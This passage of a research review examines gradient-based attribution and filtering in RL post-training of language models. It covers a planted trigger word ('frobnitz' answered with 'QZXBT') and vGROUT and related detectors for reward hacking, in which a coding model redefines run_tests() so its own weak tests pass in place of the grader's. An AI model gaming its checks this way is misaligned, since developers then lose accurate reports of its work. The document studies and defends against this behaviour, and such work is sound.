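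But a "shortcut" here is a correct solution that skips intermediate steps, so it is usually short, while the reference answers are worked out in full. One correct two-sentence solution to a ratio problem got a negative score. Shu and colleagues also looked for text patterns common among the 3-billion-parameter model's positive rollouts, and one was a final answer on its own line in the format the prompt required. The scores may therefore partly measure length and format, although several patterns among the negative rollouts were arithmetic errors.

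The filter also creates agreement that wasn't there before. Suppose 512 unrelated rollout gradients have equal lengths, and their cosines with the demonstration gradient have mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Their sum typically has a cosine of about ±0.02 with the demonstration gradient. Dropping the negative half raises the cosine to about 0.25, and I-PPO's weights raise it to about 0.30. The filtered update therefore makes the human answers more likely even if RL had no tendency to do so.

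I-PPO may therefore work partly by indirectly imitating validation answers that the PPO and GRPO baselines never use. A useful control would be PPO with a small SFT loss on the same answers. This control might do worse than I-PPO, since adding an SFT loss lowered accuracy in the joint training by Yuan and colleagues.

The scores during training give more direct evidence about whether the gradients match. For the 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, positive scores clearly outnumbered negative ones in the first 100 steps. Between steps 200 and 300, negative scores became the majority, and most scores moved close to zero. Shu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has little left to learn, and they stop training when no positive scores remain. The shift could also mean that the policy gradient stops agreeing with the human answers. The critic could also be responsible, because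 a new critic that predicts too little reward gives most rollouts positive advantages, which shrink and balance out as its predictions improve.

### Scoring rollouts against the model's own returns

The framework in *A Snapshot of Influence* needs no reference answers. To explain a single action a in situation s, it uses log π(a | s) as the target. To explain overall performance, it uses

return target = average over the buffer of Â · log π(a | s)

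where Â is the critic's estimate of the advantage. The gradient of this target is the policy gradient from the same buffer. The score therefore measures how well one record agrees with the average of all the records, and the target rests entirely on the model's own returns.

Hu and colleagues use these scores in a filter called IIF, which drops some or all of the records with negative scores before each PPO update. In a small grid game, the records with the lowest scores often had badly wrong advantages, such as a positive advantage for a move away from the goal. The filter can remove such errors if most of the records in the buffer are right. In one round of a driving task, ordinary PPO made the policy worse, and filtering that round's data tended to reduce performance further.

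*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a bias in this kind of score. The paper also compares each rollout's gradient with the batch average, but that average includes the rollout itself. This adds the gradient's squared length, divided by the batch size, to the rollout's score, so large gradients are hard to remove even if they oppose the rest of the batch. For example, if the other gradients in a batch of 64 average to a vector of length 0.2, a rollout with a gradient of length 1 gets a negative score when its cosine with that vector is below −0.08, but one with a gradient of length 10 needs a cosine below −0.79. Leaving each rollout out of its own average fixes this and gave better results in most of the paper's settings. I-PPO doesn't have this bias because its target comes from separate text.

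On six small games and control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while random filtering did worse than no filtering. Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. IIF dropped about half of the rollouts and halved the time per round. It matched ordinary PPO in about a third of the rounds and 17% of the total training time.

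For the language model, they used a target that multiplies the log-probability of the whole text by the advantage at its last token. With the token-by-token return target, IIF improved faster than PPO at first but ended at about the same level. The choice of target matters even when the rollouts are the same.

Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity task with the same model, but trained an adapter and used a milder filter. In their runs, IIF learned only slightly faster than ordinary PPO during training. RINSE, a filter based on their own estimator, reduced toxicity on test prompts more than twice as fast as IIF. The large gain in the original experiment may therefore depend on the training settings.

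### Why filtering can help without a match

IIF improves training with no demonstrations at all, so a benefit from filtering can't by itself show that demonstration gradients match policy gradients. For I-PPO, that conclusion requires ruling out simpler properties of the rollouts. The two methods have had these tests:

| Alternative explanation | I-PPO | IIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less data per update | Random filter, on the 1B model | Random filter, on small tasks |
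| Wrong or low advantages | Not tested | Advantage filter matched IIF in one grid game and failed in another |
| Any target would work | Not tested | Two related targets, with different results |
| Length of the text | Not tested | Length fixed at 30 tokens in the language task |
| Length of the gradient | Not tested | Not tested |
| Probability of the text | Not tested | Not tested |

Gradient length is a serious omission for I-PPO because it affects both a rollout's weight and the gradient being weighted. Doubling the length of a rollout's gradient doubles its score, and therefore its weight, so its contribution to the update quadruples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* reports that ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target, matched or beat targeted methods on two of three seeds.

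Improbable text can also produce harmful updates. According to *Rewards as Labels* (2026), GRPO puts no upper limit on the gradient of a failed rollout, which grows exponentially as the rollout's log-probability under the current model rises above its log-probability under the model that generated it. PPO's clipping rule doesn't limit this gradient either, and I-PPO makes two passes over each buffer, so the two probabilities can diverge. A filter that drops many failures could stabilize training just by removing some of these large gradients.

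A placebo target would test several of these explanations together. The developer could pair each validation question with the reference answer to a different question, then filter rollouts using the average gradient over these mismatched pairs. The answers would keep their style, length and format but no longer solve the questions. If this filter worked as well as I-PPO, the gain wouldn't depend on correct reasoning in the reference answers.

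*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* describes GAR, a method that avoids some of these problems. GAR scores only correct rollouts, so the ranking can't reflect a difference between success and failure. It compares each rollout with an expert solution to the same problem, averaging over tokens and using a cosine to remove the direct effects of text length and gradient length. On six problems with several valid solution methods, correct rollouts that used the expert's method had a mean cosine of 0.45 with the expert solution, compared with 0.13 for correct rollouts that used other methods.

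This is better evidence that a demonstration can rank rollouts by their content. However, GAR compares gradients with respect to the activations just before the output layer, multiplied by those activations, rather than full parameter gradients. Rollouts that use the expert's method also tend to share the expert's equations and vocabulary, which could raise the cosine even if the reasoning isn't similar at a deeper level. Rewriting the expert solution in different words and notation, but with the same method, would separate the effect of shared wording from that of shared reasoning.

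## Tracing a planted behaviour back to the rollouts that taught it

A filter such as I-PPO can improve training without finding the rollouts that taught the model a particular behaviour. To test whether gradients can identify those rollouts, an experimenter needs a behaviour whose cause is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Amit Nautiyal plants such a behaviour during RL and releases the test as BehaviorTrace. The experiment also compares a target that the experimenter wrote with one taken from the model's own responses.

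### A behaviour with a known cause

The planted behaviour is to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten examples for 200 steps, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with groups of four rollouts. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

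The behaviour emerged on all three random seeds, but its strength varied. On 20 test prompts that mentioned frobnitz without asking for QZXBT, the final models produced QZXBT 20, 8 and 14 times.

Nautiyal tested whether the boosted rollouts caused the behaviour by retraining without them, in an earlier and closely matched setup where the bonus applied throughout training. This lowered the share of test prompts answered with QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random left the share unchanged on every seed. With 20 prompts, the smallest drop is only three answers, so the evidence is convincing mainly because the contrast repeats across seeds. On the first seed, the model retrained without the boosted rollouts still answered about 65% of the prompts with QZXBT, which shows how much the ten supervised examples had already taught it.

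Retraining also measures effects that a gradient comparison at a single step can miss. In a simulated moon-landing game, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful within one round of training but helped over several rounds. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for samples from late in an episode.

The random bonus makes the boosted rollouts hard to recognize. They made up 43% to 47% of all rollouts in the first 200 steps, and only half of the rollouts could earn the bonus, so roughly 86% to 94% must have contained QZXBT. A boosted rollout and an unboosted one could have identical text, and therefore the same ∇ log π, but different advantages. If all four rollouts in a group contained QZXBT, the bonus was assigned among them at random, so on average it pushed the model neither toward the word nor away from it. At these rates, probably more than half of the groups had QZXBT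 in all four rollouts.

### The same word in two contexts

Nautiyal built one target by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply and computing the gradient that would make it more likely there. The other target is the gradient of QZXBT where the word occurs in the model's responses. The table gives the cosine similarity between each target and the gradient of the QZXBT tokens in sampled responses.

| Seed | Target from the model's responses | Target at the start of a reply |
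| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

Before the experiment, Nautiyal set a threshold of 0.05. The 95% intervals for the in-context target were entirely above it on every seed, and those for the constructed target were entirely below it.

The output layer shows why the same word can give such different gradients. Before predicting each token, the model condenses the preceding text into a vector h, the hidden state, and compares it with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient for these stored vectors. With the sign chosen to make the target token more likely, it is

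gradient for token i's vector = (1[i is the target] − pᵢ) · h

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. The gradient therefore depends on the context in two ways, through h and through the alternatives that the model considered likely. For two contexts, the cosine at this layer is the product of two simpler ones:

cosine = cos(e, e′) × cos(h, h′)

where e lists the errors 1[i is the target] − pᵢ for the whole vocabulary.

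Suppose QZXBT is a single token. At the start of a reply, the model gives it almost no probability and gives "The" a probability of 0.9. Mid-sentence, it gives QZXBT 0.6 and "a" 0.4. The two error lists have a cosine of 0.53. If the hidden states have a cosine of 0.2, the output-layer gradients have a cosine of about 0.1, although both make the same word more likely. Gradients in earlier layers also depend on context, because each is a product of the activations entering a layer and the error signal coming back to it.

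The formula also narrows down the possible sources of the negative cosine on seed 2. For the same target token, the two error lists cannot have a negative inner product, because both are positive at the target and negative or zero everywhere else. The output-layer gradients can therefore oppose each other only if the hidden states have a negative inner product. If they don't, the opposition comes from other parts of the network, and a layer-by-layer breakdown would show which.

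An anti-aligned target is worse than one unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a developer scores the QZXBT tokens in each rollout and deletes the highest-scoring rollouts. If the target is unrelated, the deletions are close to random, and comparing them with random deletion would reveal the problem. With the seed-2 target, rollouts containing QZXBT tend to rank low, so the developer deletes mostly harmless rollouts and leaves a dataset richer in QZXBT. The ranking could also be consistent from batch to batch, which would make it look reliable. Reversing the sign wouldn't always work, because on seed 1 the cosine was almost exactly zero.

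The in-context target also comes from the model's own responses, so the positive cosines don't show that a demonstration can match RL. The constructed target is the demonstration here, and it did not match. A useful next test would be to write QZXBT into the middle of a real response, at a point where the model might have used it. If the cosine then rose to the in-context level, the problem would be where the word was placed, not that a person wrote it. A developer with examples of cheating code could do the same by inserting each cheat after the failed attempts that usually precede it in a rollout.

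Part of the in-context agreement could also be an artefact. Nautiyal doesn't say whether the target included the response being scored. If it did, even 20 unrelated gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of about 0.22 with their average.

Another caveat is that the model ties its embeddings, using one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists tied embeddings for the 0.5-, 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models in this family, but not for the 7-billion-parameter model. Because the matrix is shared, every occurrence of QZXBT can change the same few rows, both when the model reads the word and when it writes it. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that gradients from the prediction side dominate the updates to the shared matrix early in pretraining. If something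 similar happens in RL, much of the cosine may come from the rows for QZXBT.

Flattery and test tampering have no rows of their own in the embedding matrix, so the result may not extend to them. Recomputing the cosines without that matrix would be a simple check. The check matters most for small models, where embeddings are a larger share of the parameters. Lopardo and colleagues put that share at 73% for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 9% for one with 2.8 billion. The in-context result comes from one made-up word in one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

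### Ranking training steps by gradient size

Nautiyal also tested whether gradients could find the boosted rollouts among all the training rollouts. This test used one gradient per training step, so all the rollouts in a step got the same score. Each method selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus, and its precision is the share of its selections that were correct.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
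| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine with the behaviour target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, over all 1,000 steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance, within the first 200 steps | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The cosine was more than four times as precise as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without using a target, was 4.2 to 4.5 times as precise as chance. This ranking beat every targeted method, including versions of TracIn, on two of the three seeds.

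Both rankings did worse than random selection from the first 200 steps would have. All the boosted rollouts come from these steps, the first fifth of training, so selecting from them at random would reach five times chance. When Nautiyal restricted the test to these steps, every method, including random selection, scored within about 0.03 of chance. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance, so the test could not have shown a large improvement.

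Gradient size identifies the early steps because of the way GRPO normalizes rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), turns the factor p(1 − p) in the earlier formula for a prompt's gradient into its square root, where p is the share of rollouts that earned the reward:

GRPO gradient = √(p(1 − p)) × (average ∇ log π of rewarded rollouts − average ∇ log π of unrewarded rollouts)

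Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this holds exactly for any finite group with two reward levels. They call the standard deviation the length of the update, although in a language model the length also depends on the difference between the two averages.

In a group of four, the factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.43 if one or three rollouts earn the reward, 0.5 if two do, and zero if none or all do. Because the nonzero values are close, the size of a step's gradient depends mostly on how many of its groups had mixed rewards. If each rollout has a 47% chance of the bonus, about 87% of groups are mixed. Once the bonus ends, a group contributes only if its rollouts differ in some other reward. The gradients are therefore larger when the bonus is active, regardless of their direction.

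*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges tiny, noisy differences in reward until they count as much as large ones. Nautiyal set no minimum for the standard deviation, so two rewards that differ by 0.01 can produce the same advantages as two that differ by 8.

Researchers had already found that gradient size distorts attribution in supervised learning. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained on this mix classified new zeros as airplanes, but standard attribution methods often failed to rank the 150 added images highest. The networks had learned these images so well that the images produced tiny gradients. Dividing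 every gradient by its length increased the rankings' area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times.

This correction made no difference in BehaviorTrace's step-level test, where cosines and raw inner products had the same precision to three decimal places. This is probably because a step in which no group has mixed rewards has a zero gradient, so it scores zero on both measures and ranks below any step with a positive score.

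The same problem can arise without a planted bonus. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups in one run gave no gradient, also with four rollouts per group. For groups of eight, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% give no gradient on a large set of maths problems. When a model first learns to overwrite the tests that grade its code, problems it had always failed begin to get mixed rewards, and their gradients grow. But the same happens when it first learns a correct algorithm, so a developer can't tell from gradient size which of the two the model has learned.

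### Fluency as a substitute for the behaviour

To compare responses within a step, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each response, using the model saved at step 100. The responses were new because the training logs didn't include the original text. Nautiyal tested whether a method could rank a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. The AUC is the probability that the method orders such a pair correctly, and chance is 0.5. This is easier than attribution, because a method can succeed by recognizing the word without identifying which rollouts taught it.

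A baseline that used no gradients did at least as well as every gradient method. It ranked responses by fluency, the average log-probability the model gave their tokens. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, gradient size 0.721, and the cosine with the target at most 0.669. On the other two seeds, fluency reached 0.78 to 0.80.

At step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it tended to have a low probability under the model. Almost any score related to probability will therefore separate responses with QZXBT from those without it, even if the score has nothing to do with QZXBT. The effect was weakest on seed 2, where the behaviour was least common, as expected under this explanation.

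Gradient size is one of the scores related to probability. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave the token. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and updated only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, token probabilities across the vocabulary of the sampled text changed in nearly the same pattern as with a full update. Low-probability tokens dominate the update only while the rollouts are fresh. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* finds that high-probability tokens become dominant as the rollouts grow stale.

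This also explains why the direction seen in the QZXBT tokens is hard to detect in a whole response. If the model gives a QZXBT token a probability of 0.93, that token's gradient is about a tenth as long as the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.3. Suppose instead that all the gradients are equally long. If one token in a hundred has a cosine of 0.23 with the target and the other gradients are unrelated, the whole response still has a cosine of only about 0.023. Nautiyal suggests scoring individual tokens or passages instead of whole rollouts.

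One result doesn't fit the fluency explanation. The responses with QZXBT were more fluent, so they should have had smaller gradients. Ranking the largest gradients first should then have put them last, with an AUC below 0.5, but the AUC was 0.721. Unless the ranking put the smallest gradients first, something else made these gradients large. Response length is a plausible cause, because the loss averages over the tokens in a response, and an average of a few unrelated gradients is larger than an average of many. If the responses with QZXBT were shorter, they could have larger gradients despite being more fluent, and BehaviorTrace doesn't control for this.

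### Opposite verdicts from the same experiment

Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict linearly within a group. For the target, this test used a contrastive pair, a written sentence containing QZXBT minus the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. The resulting AUCs, with 95% intervals, were:

| Seed | Direction (cosine with the target) | Gradient size alone |
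| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Seed 0 alone would suggest that a gradient's size carries information and its direction does not, while seed 1 supports the opposite conclusion. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to beat both chance and gradient size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met that standard, and the interval on seed 1 was slightly too wide at 0.152.

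Sampling new responses from the same models changed the results again. Direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on seed 1, where it was no longer distinguishable from chance, and from 0.486 to 0.446 on seed 0.

Nautiyal argues that an interval from one set of responses understates the uncertainty because it leaves out variation between sets and between training runs. The variation between training runs is well supported. If the intervals are accurate, gradient size differs between seeds 0 and 1 by about 3.5 standard errors, which is too much for the choice of responses to explain. Ordinary sampling error is enough to explain the different result when responses were redrawn for seed 1, though. The interval around 0.624 implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the second estimate was equally precise, the two differ by only about 1.8 standard errors, and both are compatible with a true value near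 0.575. The verdict changed because the signal is weak and the test depends only on whether an interval includes 0.5. More responses from each model would reduce the sampling error, but measuring how much the answer depends on the seed requires more training runs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that influence varies considerably between seeds in supervised learning, so the instability isn't unique to RL. Attribution can still work in post-training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that began to comply with harmful requests during DPO training. It traces this behaviour to training data with probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Removing the data that the probes flagged and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. DPO is an easier setting than online RL, though, because its dataset is fixed.

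### Controls for attribution in RL

Nautiyal turns these problems into a checklist for anyone testing an attribution method in RL:

- Compare it with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Before setting a threshold for success, check how far above chance a perfect method could score.
- Use gradients that cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
- Build the target in the context where the behaviour occurs.
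- Compare the method with a fluency baseline, and control for fluency in the results.
- Repeat the test with several training seeds and several sets of responses.

I would add a control for response length, and leave each response out of any target used to score it. The checklist can't replace retraining. Nautiyal's retraining check removed rollouts already known to have received the bonus, so it established the cause of the behaviour but didn't test any method's ranking. The direct test would remove the rollouts that a method ranks highest, retrain on several seeds, and check whether QZXBT becomes rarer than after removing the same number of rollouts at random.

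## Hand-written pairs of cheating and honest answers

Even for QZXBT, a single made-up word, the gradient of a written example did not match the gradients of the model's own uses of it. Cheating in code is harder to match because a model can do it in many ways. A developer who wants to block it in advance has no cheating rollouts to learn from, only hand-written examples, usually pairs of cheating and honest answers. In 2026, a small project called vGROUT tested whether about twenty such pairs are enough to identify a 4-billion-parameter model's cheating rollouts during RL.

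### A coding environment with a loophole

vGROUT uses rl-rewardhacking, an environment released in December 2025. Qwen3-4B writes Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), whose assert statements raise an error if a result is wrong. The model's code can define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real one. The prompt mentions the function's name but not the loophole. An answer earns 3 points if run_tests() raises no error, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. It counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's own version of the tests and fails the real ones.

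Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. During GRPO training, it found the loophole in every run after about 80 to 100 steps, and then cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but redefined the test function anyway. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some contained only test cases that the model's wrong solution could pass.

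The environment's developers also compared several interventions, with three training runs each. With perfect labels, penalizing cheating rollouts kept cheating near zero, and dropping them from the update kept it at 0.9%. The filter didn't remove correct solutions that redefined the tests, and these became more common, which may have sustained the habit. When the labels were 90% accurate, cheating averaged 15% with the penalty, because it became dominant in one run. A detected cheat lost its 3 points but kept the 0.5 for formatting, so the average cheat earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than an honest failure did.

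A probe on the model's activations did better than the 90% labels. When used as a penalty, it kept cheating at 0% in all three runs, although it classified only about 80% of rollouts correctly. Its training examples came from models that had already learned to cheat in this environment, so they were probably much closer to the later rollouts than hand-written code would be. A language model judge was less reliable. When it decided which rollouts to drop, two of three runs ended in cheating. Explicitly asking the model to cheat during training, then removing that request at test time, gave modest and variable protection.

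### From twenty pairs to a routing rule

vGROUT runs a cheating and an honest answer to the same problem through the model, subtracts one result from the other, and averages over the pairs:

direction = average over pairs of [v(cheating answer) − v(honest answer)]

The vector v can be the model's activations as it processes the answer, or ∇ log π of the answer. The activations can come from the residual stream (the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to) or from inside an adapter. vGROUT's classifier tests also divide the mean difference by its standard error, which gives more weight to dimensions where the difference is consistent across pairs. A rollout's score is the inner product of its v with the direction.

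In a technique called gradient routing, the score determines which parameters a rollout can update. The model has two adapters. Rollouts that look like cheating update a quarantine adapter, which the developer deletes after training, and rollouts that look honest update the adapter that stays. Ambiguous rollouts can update both.

Earlier work found that routing still works when 40 to 50% of the unwanted examples have no label. Once the quarantined parameters have learned a behaviour, they tend to absorb later updates for it. Wrong labels may do more damage than missing ones, because if an honest solution is routed to the quarantined parameters, the developer later deletes the skill it taught along with them. vGROUT therefore needs a direction that is rarely wrong when it flags a rollout. This is an assumption, because the earlier experiments varied only the share of missing labels.

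### Vampires and werewolves

The first results looked excellent. To shorten a run from over 40 hours to 5, the experimenter added four cheating answers from a teacher to each batch of about 32 for the first 30 steps. The model being trained wrote all the other answers. The table gives the share of cheating answers on held-out problems after the quarantine adapter was deleted.

| Direction used for routing | Cheating |
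| --- | --- |
| Cheating versus honest code | 0 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

As a placebo, the experimenter built a direction from pairs about vampires and werewolves, and it worked as well as one built from cheating code. This result exposed a flaw in the design. Early in training, nearly all the cheating answers came from the teacher and all the honest ones came from the model. Routing could therefore succeed by separating the teacher's off-policy text from the model's on-policy text, without detecting cheating.

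Almost any direction can separate the teacher's answers from the model's, because texts from two authors differ in many ways, such as comments, variable names and length. Suppose the activations have 2,500 dimensions with independent noise, and the two sources' means differ by one standard deviation in each. The difference between the means is then 50 standard deviations long. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with this difference, so it separates the sources by one standard deviation. If it points toward the teacher's answers, it ranks a teacher answer above a model answer about 76% of the time. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 separates the sources by five standard deviations and almost never ranks them in the wrong order.

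The gap between the placebo and the random direction is weaker evidence. Each evaluation used 32 problems, so a rate of 0.094 would be three cheating answers, and a difference between three and zero could easily be chance. The random direction also lay outside the subspace in which the adapters operate, while the other two directions lay inside it, so a random direction within that subspace would be a fairer control. One placebo is also too few, because an unrelated direction could just as easily have pointed the other way and sent the cheats to the adapter that is kept.

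Cheating stayed near zero for another 30 steps after the teacher's answers stopped. Absorption could explain this, because the quarantine adapter had by then learned the cheat from about 120 teacher examples. Further updates toward cheating may have kept going to that adapter even if the direction no longer identified them. The final result can therefore be good even if the classifier stopped working halfway through training.

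Adding four honest solutions from the same teacher to each batch would have made the source less informative, but the mixture would still have been artificial, with far more successful answers than the model produces itself. *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, which the project published as a starting checkpoint for later runs, also had a warm-up on teacher demonstrations.

### The test on the model's own rollouts

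The corrected test examined whether a direction could separate the model's own cheating from its own honest work. The experimenter removed the teacher, saved the first checkpoint that produced both a cheat and an honest solution, and collected rollouts.

The measure is F0.5, which combines precision, the share of flagged rollouts that really cheat, with recall, the share of cheating rollouts that the classifier flags:

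F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall. A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.44.

The experimenter wrote some pairs by hand and had the model write others by asking it for a cheating and an honest answer to the same prompt. The experimenter also computed an "oracle" direction by applying the same formula to rollouts with true labels.

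| Source of the direction | Weight gradients | Residual stream | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written pairs | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels (oracle) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In weight gradients, the hand-written pairs scored half as high as the placebo. A classifier with a score of 0.19 that catches half of the cheats has a precision of about 0.16, so about five out of six rollouts it flags are honest. At the same recall, the pairs the model wrote have a precision of about 0.43. Full training runs confirmed that these directions were not good enough for routing.

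The scores are hard to compare with chance because they depend on how common cheating is. In *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, a checkpoint from about the same stage, the model cheats in 6.6% of training rollouts. At that rate, a classifier that flags everything scores 0.08, so the placebo's 0.37 would be well above chance, and it might be responding to something that accompanies cheating, such as shorter code. If the model cheats in a third of the test rollouts, flagging everything scores about 0.38, and the placebo does no better than that. The rate can also change quickly. The same page reports about 84% cheating on held-out problems ten steps later, although the later checkpoint's own page reports 9% during training.

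Model-written pairs scored much better than hand-written ones in weight gradients but slightly worse in the residual stream. A likely reason is that hand-written code contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and these dominate its gradient. Activations don't include the model's prediction error, so they may depend less on whether the model would have written the text. The scores come from a single run, and if it contained only a few dozen cheats, differences of 0.05 or even 0.1 may be noise.

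### What the oracle adds

The oracle scores 0.69 in the residual stream, so a single direction can separate much of the cheating from the honest work. Hand-written pairs do not yield that direction. They close only about a quarter of the gap between the placebo and the oracle in the residual stream, and none of it in weight gradients.

But the oracle's score of 0.57 in weight gradients is also too low for reliable routing. At a recall of one half, about four in ten flagged rollouts would be honest. So even if the demonstration gradients had perfectly matched the average difference between cheating and honest rollouts, the direction would still have classified single rollouts poorly.

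The oracle isn't a true upper limit either, because the pairs that the model wrote beat it inside the adapter and at its output. An average difference doesn't give the direction that maximizes F0.5, even when it is computed from correct labels. A classifier trained to maximize F0.5 on the same labels would better estimate what the gradients contain.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they contain more. Its method computes the gradient of each of the model's own responses with respect to small adapters in five layers, compresses it and scales it to unit length. A clustering algorithm then divides the responses into two groups, and a language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group is cheating. On coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer, the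 method detected cheating with an F1 score of about 80% (F1 weights precision and recall equally). On mathematics, it beat a classifier trained on hidden states in most comparisons, which is the reverse of the oracle's ordering in vGROUT.

The numbers aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints where cheating was already widespread. If half of the responses cheat, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 67%. Their result does show that gradients can separate cheating from honest responses when both come from the model. Two clusters can also capture differences that a single hand-made direction misses.

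### Starting an adapter from the pairs

vGROUT then dropped the classifier and used the pairs to choose the adapters' starting values. One half of an adapter started along the cheating-minus-honest direction and the other half along its opposite. The idea was that cheating updates would collect in the half where they already had a head start, and the experimenter could delete that half after training.

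The trained model, whose rollouts needed no labels, cheated at a rate of 0.529 with the whole adapter active. Without the adapter's cheating half, the rate fell 63% to 0.195, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems.

The control reversed the signs. If the pairs had directed cheating into one half of the adapter, the reversal should have put it in the half that is kept, and deleting the other half should have had little effect. Instead, the final cheating rate was 0.22, with 15% of problems solved. On 32 problems, the difference between 0.22 and 0.195 is less than one answer. Most of the reduction may therefore come from deleting half of what the adapter learned, regardless of which half. A clearer test would delete each half in turn from the same trained model.

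### A shortcut direction that does track cheating

Wu and Tang (2026) got a very different result in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They studied almost the same loophole, in which a model can rewrite run_tests() on LeetCode problems, but they built their directions from sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, both sentences describe a metric that rewards closing support tickets. One continues with a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other with a plan to fix the underlying problem. Wu and Tang took activations at the last token of each sentence, from layers 60 to 75% of the way through the model, and averaged the differences over 60 pairs. The resulting "shortcut" direction ordered all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

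They recomputed the direction after RL, once on a model that had learned to cheat and once on a model trained without the loophole. Both new directions had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original. This shows that the models still represented the sentences in nearly the same way, but not that cheating rollouts lie along the direction, because every computation used the same sentences. Directions from other pairs of sentences might be just as stable, since RL with small adapters changes a model little.

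The shortcut score separated cheating from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. These other directions are effectively placebos, and their low scores make it unlikely that a general difference between early and late rollouts explains the result. But the shortcut direction may still respond to any answer that includes a test function. Honest solutions that include harmless tests would make a harder comparison.

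Wu and Tang then used the score to change the rewards. Within each group of rollouts for one prompt, they express a rollout's score as z, its distance above the group average in standard deviations. Rollouts at or below the average keep their reward r. For the others, the more effective version of the method uses

new reward = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

and computes advantages from the new rewards. The table gives percentages with α = 2. Wu and Tang measured accuracy without the loophole, so it reflects real solutions.

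| Model | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, 4B | 99.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 78.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 75.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

A penalty from a general-purpose language-model judge left slightly more cheating, 31.6% on Phi and 23.6% on Llama.

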